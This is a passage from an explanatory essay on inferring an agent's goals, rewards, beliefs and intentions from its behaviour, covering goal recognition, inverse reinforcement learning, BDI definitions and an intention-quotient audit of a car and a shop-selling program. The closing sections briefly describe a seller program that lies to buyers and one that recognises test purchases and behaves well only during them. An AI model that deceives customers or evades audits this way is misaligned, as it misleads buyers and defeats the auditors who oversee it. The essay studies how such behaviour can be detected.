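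The method tolerates mistakes by the agent, unlike an earlier one by the same researchers. In their "Noisy Walk" example, an agent on a grid wanders so much that its path isn't part of an optimal plan for any of six possible goals. The earlier method would have ruled out all six. After six steps, the new method ranks goal C above goal A because C has a lower Δ (about 0.8, compared with about 3.2 for A). After eleven steps, only E, the agent's true goal, remains likely.

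In a test with 20 possible goals, a simulated agent arranged six lettered blocks to spell a word, and the observer saw a sample of its actions. Ramírez and Geffner used an optimal planner to calculate the costs and averaged the results over 15 problems per row:

| Share of actions seen | True goal among the most likely | Number of goals tied as most likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | always | 6 |
| 50% | always | 2.23 |
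| 100% | always | 1.13 |

Even a complete record of actions sometimes left two or more goals tied as the most likely. A faster planner, which stopped at the first plan it found, took about 53 seconds per problem instead of 20 minutes or more. It never ranked the true goal among the most likely when given 10% of the actions, and did so 73% of the time when given all of them. The simulated agents in this test followed optimal plans, so they fitted the method's assumptions better than most real agents would.

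The most important assumption here is that both the agent and the observer have complete information about the initial state, so an agent in this model can't have a false belief about where things are. If the robot goes to shelf M because its map wrongly shows the lens there, the observer will conclude that it wants whatever is on shelf M.

The formula is also approximate, because it considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one includes the observed action, that action should have a probability of 1 in 4, but the formula gives it 1 in 2. Goal recognition has since become a field of its own. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) presents the cost difference as an established approach, and also cites a finding by Vered and Kaminka that a ratio of costs ranks goals similarly.

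### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts without a list of goals. It looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to every step an agent could take, such that the agent's behaviour would earn a high total. Rewards that come later usually count for less. Suppose a courier robot's rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, and consider two reward functions for it:

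| Step | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| picks up the lens | 0 | 9 |
| waits while carrying it | 0 | −1 |
| puts it back | 0 | −10 |
| delivers it | 20 | 10 |

Picking up the lens and delivering it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 under the first function and 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 under the second. With one step of waiting in between, both totals fall to 16.2. If the courier picks up the lens and puts it back, both totals are 0. A courier that cares only about delivery therefore behaves exactly like one that gets half its satisfaction from having the lens on board, so an observer can't tell from the courier's behaviour whether it intends to carry the lens for its own sake or only as a means.

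Potential shaping turns the first function into the second. It assigns each state a value Φ, here 10 while the courier is carrying the lens and 0 otherwise. It then adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is 0.9. This works for any choice of Φ.

Chance creates another kind of ambiguity. Suppose a carrier loses half its parcels. One seller gets a reward of 10 if the parcel arrives and nothing if it's lost, and another seller gets the reverse. Both get an average reward of 5 from using the carrier, so the observer can't tell which seller wants its parcels to arrive. This is called S′-redistribution, because it shifts reward between the possible next states, S′, without changing the average.

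*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that these two are the only ambiguities if the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. Such an agent chooses better actions more often, and the odds depend on how much better they are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to maximum causal entropy, a related model of nearly rational behaviour. If the agent always acts optimally, its behaviour reveals even less, because an observer can see which actions are best but not how much better they are.

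Observing the sellers in different circumstances can resolve some of this ambiguity. If they switch to a carrier that delivers 90% of its parcels, using it is worth 9 to the first seller and 1 to the second, and they may start to behave differently.

### When the agent may be irrational

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about inferring what people want, but its argument applies to any agent. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases.

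A seller that always delivers lenses may want its customers to have them and choose its actions well. It may instead want to keep the lenses from them and always choose the action that is worst by its own standards. Or it may want nothing and simply deliver. All three explanations fit its behaviour perfectly. Any reward function can be made to fit in this way, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour from it. More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict what the agent will do in every state.

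Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much either. The third explanation is about as simple as possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The second adds only two minus signs to the first. A realistic account of the agent's actual wants and weaknesses is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal, since the length of a description depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. They conclude that the observer needs "normative" assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which the observer can't get from observation alone.

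It seems sensible to assume that a program that sells things for a shop more or less succeeds at its purpose, because shops don't usually pay for programs that systematically defeat their own purposes. But this assumption is based on what we know about shops rather than on the log.

### Beliefs as summaries of past input

Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, define mental states directly in terms of an agent's history. Their observer sees the information that the agent receives and the actions that it takes. They assume that the agent is deterministic, so two copies with the same inputs are always in the same state. Whatever the agent believes or intends must then depend on its past inputs. Their definitions are simple:

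- An agent *believes* a fact if it has received the information that the fact is true, and no information to the contrary since.
- A statement about the agent's history represents an *intention* if it meets two conditions. Whenever the statement is true and the agent believes that it has an opportunity, it sooner or later acts. And it never acts unless the statement was true and the agent believed that it had the opportunity.
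- *Desire* follows the same pattern one level up, with a further reason in place of the opportunity and the intention in place of the action.

They illustrate this with an animal that sometimes sees food, which a screen may block:

| Trace | Food in view at times 0 to 5 | Screen present at | Animal eats at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, no, yes, yes, yes, yes | 0, 2 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | no, yes, no, yes, yes, yes | 2 | 5 |
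| 3 | no, no, yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 | never |
| 4 | yes, no, yes, yes, yes, yes | 2, 3 | 5 |

Jonker and colleagues propose that the animal intends to eat when it sees food and has previously seen food disappear. This explains why it never eats in trace 3, where the food never disappears. However, another statement fits all four traces just as well: the animal intends to eat when it sees food and also saw some at time 0 or time 1. If an animal has had food in view from the start, the first statement predicts that it will never eat, while the second predicts that it will eat once the screen is gone. A fifth trace could rule out one of them, but other statements would always fit the traces equally well.

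The definition of belief is crude. Under it, a seller that hears one lens has arrived and a customer has taken one doesn't believe that none is left, unless somebody tells it so. A program that discards every message unread counts as believing all of them. Jonker and colleagues say that one can replace these assumptions with better ones for a particular application.

Their framework is also useful for agents that do have an internal list of beliefs. By their definition, an entry represents a belief only if it is present exactly when the agent's history implies it should be. Suppose a stock feed reports to the AgentSpeak seller from the earlier example that no lens is left, but the entry in_stock(lens) stays in the seller's belief base. The entry then fails the test, even though the seller consults it whenever a buyer asks. To apply the test, the auditor needs to see the seller's inputs but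 doesn't have to know which other entries to compare.

### A car, a pedestrian and a slippery road

More recent work has tried to determine whether an agent brought about a harmful event on purpose. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) remark that this is easy for BDI agents, because their intentions can be read in the code. It isn't always so easy, since an entry recorded as an intention may influence nothing else in the program. Machine-learned agents have no such entries, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues examine an agent's policy, which specifies its action in every state. They model its surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with fixed probabilities.

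For each state s, a model checker calculates three probabilities of reaching the event: the highest that any policy could achieve, the lowest, and the agent's own. Two measures follow:

```
scope of agency      σ(s)  =  P_max(s) − P_min(s)
intention-quotient   ρ(s)  =  (P_agent(s) − P_min(s)) / σ(s)
```

The scope measures how much the agent could influence the event. The quotient is 1 if the agent does all it could to bring the event about, and 0 if it does all it could to avoid it. To judge a whole sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states with a larger scope.

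In their experiment, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. The researchers compared the car only with policies that don't stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, so that the car wouldn't look bad next to one that never moves. They required a scope of at least 0.5 for any verdict. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counted as evidence of intention, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against. (The printed definition of a collision requires the two to be close in one direction *or* the other, which would include a pedestrian far down the road. It presumably should say "and".)

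In the recorded accident, the car had a quotient of 0.73, meaning it behaved almost as badly as possible, but a scope of 0.18, meaning even the best driver could hardly have changed the outcome on that road. The researchers therefore generated similar scenarios, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was present. They added five scenarios at a time until they could reach a verdict or had 100, and repeated the analysis for two other cars.

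| Car | Scenarios | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The added scenarios clearly separated three cars that were hard to tell apart from the original accident alone. Whether the verdicts are right is less clear, because the comparison includes no independent evidence of what each car was trying to do. A car that is only trying to arrive quickly and ignores pedestrians might also get a high quotient, though most people would call its behaviour reckless rather than murderous.

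Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show what the agent believes, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intention. The method also requires the agent's complete policy and an accurate model of its surroundings, which is far more than a record of one accident provides. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses both measures to analyse intention after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm, to help determine responsibility.

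### Did the seller mean to cheat?

An auditor could apply the same measures to a seller. Suppose a lens is out of stock, only the moment of the seller's reply counts, and a buyer who hears "in stock" pays with probability 0.8. The event is that the buyer pays for the missing lens. A careless seller repeats whatever its record says, while a liar always says "in stock".

| Seller's record | Highest and lowest probability | Careless seller's quotient | Liar's quotient |
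|---|---|---|---|
| "in stock" (outdated) | 0.8 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "out of stock" | 0.8 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

The honest seller looks as guilty as the liar in the first situation, but the second separates them, so adding scenarios helps here too. But the average depends on which scenarios the auditor adds. If the record is outdated in half of them, the careless seller gets 0.5, which gives no verdict. If it is outdated in four out of five, the careless seller gets 0.8, which counts as evidence that it meant to cheat.

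The auditor can avoid this by comparing the seller only with others that see just the record and always sell when the record lists the item as in stock. This is similar to how the researchers excluded cars that stop for no reason. In the first situation, all of these sellers give the same answer, so the scope is zero and the situation no longer affects any seller's quotient. The careless seller's quotient is now 0 and the liar's is 1. This is the right result, but the auditor reached it by deciding in advance that a reasonable seller trusts its record.

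A similar choice of scenarios helps distinguish side effects from intended outcomes. A seller that dispatches its last lens makes an empty shelf as likely as possible, so by this measure it seems to intend the shelf to be empty. The auditor can add a scenario in which a new lens arrives before the dispatch and check whether the seller keeps the new lens in stock.

### Changing the situation and reading the code

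An auditor who can intervene can create a revealing situation, rather than waiting for one to occur as an auditor with only old records must. For example, an auditor who controls the stock feed could report that the lens is gone while it is still on the shelf. If the seller now says "out of stock", its answers follow the information it receives. If it still says "in stock", its statement is true but contradicts the latest report it received.

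The auditor could also change what the seller has to gain. Both sellers in the earlier example said "in stock" whenever a sale was worth more than 4.5. If the auditor raises the value of a sale from 4 to 5 and leaves the stock feed alone, both will switch to saying "in stock". This shows that their answers depend on something other than their information about stock, though it doesn't reveal what either seller believes. An honest seller might check its shelf more carefully before a more valuable sale, so the auditor should make sure that the seller hasn't received new information in the meantime.

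Jonker and colleagues describe a similar intervention among people. A manager notices that an employee avoids urgent tasks when he has had no warning, thinks colleagues could do them, and has a full schedule. The manager can warn him in advance, tell him that only he has the expertise, or take something off his schedule. The aim is to prevent the behaviour, but each step also tests part of the explanation. If the employee still avoids urgent tasks after a warning, the manager has misunderstood his motives.

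Experiments may miss rare behaviour. If a seller lies in one sale out of a thousand, chosen at random, 100 test purchases have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 purchases. A seller that recognises test purchases and behaves well during them could pass any number of tests. An auditor who has the code may find the condition that triggers the lie by reading the code or model checking it, without guessing which purchase would trigger it.

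The auditor could also tell from the code that the two greenhouse programs are the same, but would have to look next door to find out whether there is a sprinkler there.

Code also doesn't fully settle what an agent wants. An auditor who finds a planning routine in a seller's program can rule out the explanation that the seller wants nothing and merely delivers. But if the routine always picks the action with the lowest number, the seller may be avoiding something bad and choosing well, or pursuing something good and choosing as badly as it can. A variable name such as "cost" suggests the first reading, but a programmer can call a variable anything.
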